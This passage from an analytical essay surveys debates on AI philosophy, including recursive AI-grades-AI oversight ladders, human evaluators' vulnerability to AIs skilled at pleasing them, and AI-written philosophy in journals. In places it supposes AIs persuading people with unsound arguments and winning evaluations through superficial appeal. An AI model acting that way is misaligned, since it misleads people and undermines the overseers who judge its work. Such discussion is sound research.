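In the LessWrong comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai objected that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that human evaluations don't seem safe against an AI with superhuman skill at satisfying them. An AI could also look competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. Philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on others, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find a compromise, and Dai finds none of these options attractive.

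Carlsmith's essay anticipates part of this last objection by comparing "whose version of philosophy?" with the question of whose values an AI should serve, which anyone who aligns an AI already faces. The comparison is fair, but somebody still has to choose a version of philosophy.

Another commenter warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy. Reflective equilibrium gives intuitions some weight, so an AI trained to seek it will be biased against *u*, the dismissal of far-fetched intuitions. Every defence of hedonism in the experience machine graph depends on *u*, so the choice of method would weaken hedonism before the debate begins.

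### AIs that grade their successors

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, proposed a more ambitious plan in a July 2026 guest post for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is part of a larger case for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, which he had made in June in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026).

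In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan to improve AI philosophy as an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers modify the AIs to make them more competent. If the philosophers can recognise work better than their own, this should produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders try to assess competence regardless of whether they agree with the conclusions. That seems possible in principle, since experts could tell a good critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument from a bad one with the same conclusion.

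Every level depends on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. The post accepts that graders could lose this advantage at some level, but says it would be a bit surprising if they lost it abruptly. However, Parfit's readers today can draw on decades of published criticism, and admirers of his work still disagree about whether its conclusions are true.

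Argument graphs support the premise that judging is easier than producing when the claim is that a view is defensible. A simple program can check a position however clever the AI that found it, so philosophers could use the same program on every generation of AIs and wouldn't need the ladder. They would need it for judgements that no such program can make, such as whether *b* really defeats *m*, or whether someone has left out a good objection. The complexity results give no reason to think that the premise holds for those judgements.

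Small errors could also grow from round to round as the winning AIs become the next graders. Suppose graders score each AI by its true quality plus half its superficial appeal, the two vary independently and equally, and developers keep the best-scoring of 100 candidates. The first round then raises quality by about 2.2 standard deviations and appeal by 1.1. If later graders use the same weights, quality keeps improving faster than appeal. But graders that won partly through appeal may give it more weight. If that weight doubles every round, the fourth round raises quality by only 0.6 standard deviations and appeal by 2.4. The work would still steadily improve by those graders' scores, and the original philosophers might no longer understand it well enough to correct them.

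In 2025, GPT-5's ratings of critiques differed more from an expert's than other experts' ratings did, so even the first handover from people to AIs looked premature. On Forethought's podcast, host Fin Moorhouse doubted that recursive self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

Philosophers could test the premise on people by having undergraduates grade work by doctoral students, then comparing those grades with the ones professors reach after long discussion. A harder test would let the undergraduates choose which doctoral students grade the professors. If the final grades were much worse than the grades professors reached, adding more levels of graders would be dangerous.

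Bentham's Bulldog proposes climbing several ladders with different AIs and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. This treats agreement among a few AIs as evidence that all defensible positions agree. If one defensible position in ten rejects a conclusion and five AIs each adopt a position at random, there is a 59% chance that all five accept the conclusion. AIs with similar training would be even more likely to share an error. The method works better for refuting a consensus, because that takes only one ladder ending in a defensible position that attacks the conclusion.

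The ladders might also never converge. The post acknowledges that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know many things that consistency alone can't establish, such as that the universe is not five minutes old, so philosophical competence must involve more than form. That is a reason to think such knowledge exists, but it doesn't give a grader a way to recognise it. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

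The post also presents the researcher Carl Shulman's idea for choosing which AI to trust on philosophy without grading any philosophy. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the philosophy of the one that did best.

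The overseer would check the AI's record rather than any claim about the debate. But two sets of rules could do equally well on the checkable questions and still give different answers about *u* and *v*, since no forecast tests an intuition about the experience machine. The plan would need evidence that skill on checkable questions carries over to such disputes. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it might not, but thinks the plan comes about as close to assurance as anyone can get.

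### Philosophical method as a bottleneck

Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares doing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators at the time could produce convincing landscapes but gave people four or six fingers. Clear pictures of hands made up little of their training data, just as good philosophy makes up little of the text that language models learn from. But developers could photograph more hands, use what people know about anatomy, and see at a glance whether a hand looked right. They have no comparable ways to improve AI philosophy. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands by 2025, as one would expect from the analogy for a skill with quick feedback.

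A commenter asked why AIs wouldn't learn philosophy from existing texts and human evaluation. The commenter thought people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and wouldn't give them power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter added that bad philosophy can look good, but so can bad economic policy. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but philosophical mistakes may be harder to undo if people use future technology to lock in their current values, or if AIs learn to persuade them with bad arguments they can't resist.

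The underlying problem is a lack of metaphilosophy, an understanding of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the opposing view of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that philosophy is one science among others, with broadly similar methods, and advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If so, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post still concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter points out that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data, while philosophy has nothing similar.

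Argument graphs solve only a small part of the problem. They define exactly what it takes to defend a position, so developers could train an AI on millions of graphs with instant feedback. The AI would become very good at finding defences but wouldn't learn which attacks succeed, so it might seem much better at philosophy than it was. The theory also doesn't settle which semantics a judge should use. To choose between the preferred and grounded verdicts on *x*, for example, a judge needs a view about philosophical method.

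A persuasive argument can have a hidden flaw, so the overseer has to check whether a good objection exists. Confirming that none exists is a coNP problem even when the argument graph is finished, so Dai is right that a lack of visible flaws is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

It is less clear that metaphilosophy is the bottleneck. Dai would need evidence that ordinary training leaves AIs much worse at philosophy than at other tasks. The rating data are mixed, since more capable models judged critiques better but longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Dai would also need to show that people could make enough progress on metaphilosophy in time. Few people were working on it in 2023, when *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* described one person who was fairly sure of a solution but too busy to publish it.

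Dai suspects that if AIs overtake people in most areas but lag in philosophy, it will be too late to stop. In a follow-up to the comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai allowed one narrow exception, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that calls for a pause.

### Authorship as a way to ration attention

Judging philosophy takes time, and AIs can write it faster than anyone can read it. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued that journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He argues that expert authorship is evidence that a text's view deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same words. Who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound,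 but readers can't examine every argument closely, so they need a quick way to choose which ones to examine.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think an expert can fix this by checking an AI's draft, because readers easily accept an approximate word where a writer would search for the right one. Checking a draft is easier than writing one partly because people do it less carefully. He doesn't reject every use of AI in philosophical writing, however.

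Some evidence supports using authorship as a filter, including the gap in quality between the researchers' long critiques and the models' critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a conversation with somebody at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of previously open problems, but only about ten were worth reading. At an hour per paper, a reader would need about 100 hours to find each good one.

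Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but objected that journals have no public way to verify who chose them. Editors would have to rely on pledges and their own impressions, which would favour authors they already trusted and undermine anonymous review. Pledges look unreliable given a study by He and Bu, cited by another commenter, in which only 76 out of 75,000 papers disclosed using AI.

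Experts disagree about whether detection software can help. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees not to use AI detectors, because the detectors' accuracy is questionable and uploading a manuscript may breach confidentiality. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that the detector Pangram rarely flags ordinary human writing as AI writing. But a detector that rarely makes this error may still miss a lot of AI writing, and it can't identify an AI's argument that someone has put into their own words.

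A different objection, from Dale Miller, is that once a leading journal such as *Ethics* has published a paper, readers already have strong evidence that it is worth reading, so it may hardly matter who wrote it. Another commenter replied that published papers vary greatly in quality and that the author has usually thought hardest about the topic. Miller accepted this for authors whose work a reader respects, but not for unknown authors. In any case, editors can't rely on publication as evidence when deciding what to publish.

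When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians set about checking it. Matthew Braham asked why philosophers should treat AI work differently. Patrick Lin answered that philosophy usually has no clear, verifiable answers, so AI users could overwhelm a discussion with instant arguments. Braham replied that some philosophical claims can be checked, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent.

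Both have a point, because whether authorship matters depends on what the AI claims. If it presents a defensible position in an agreed graph, the author is irrelevant. If it claims that no defence exists, or that all defensible positions agree, readers may have to decide whether the claim is worth a long investigation. Authorship doesn't verify any of these claims, but it could help readers make that decision and choose which new arguments to consider adding to the graph.

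Schwitzgebel would need to show that authorship still predicts quality when readers have other signals that are easy to get. An AI reviewer might provide one. Braham had Claude grade 49 short exam answers and found it more consistent than his own marking, which varied as he tired. But this was one teacher's experience, and applying a fixed grading scheme is much easier than judging original philosophy.

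Filtering out AI-written philosophy also has a drawback, and how serious it is depends on what the filter removes. Readers may lose little by ignoring an AI-written defence of hedonism if people have already written better ones. But suppose only an AI has thought of the reply to *q*, the objection that people's answers about imaginary machines don't predict their choices. Readers who skip AI-written philosophy would then accept *q*, and with it *b* and hedonism, even if the reply they missed was only one sentence long.
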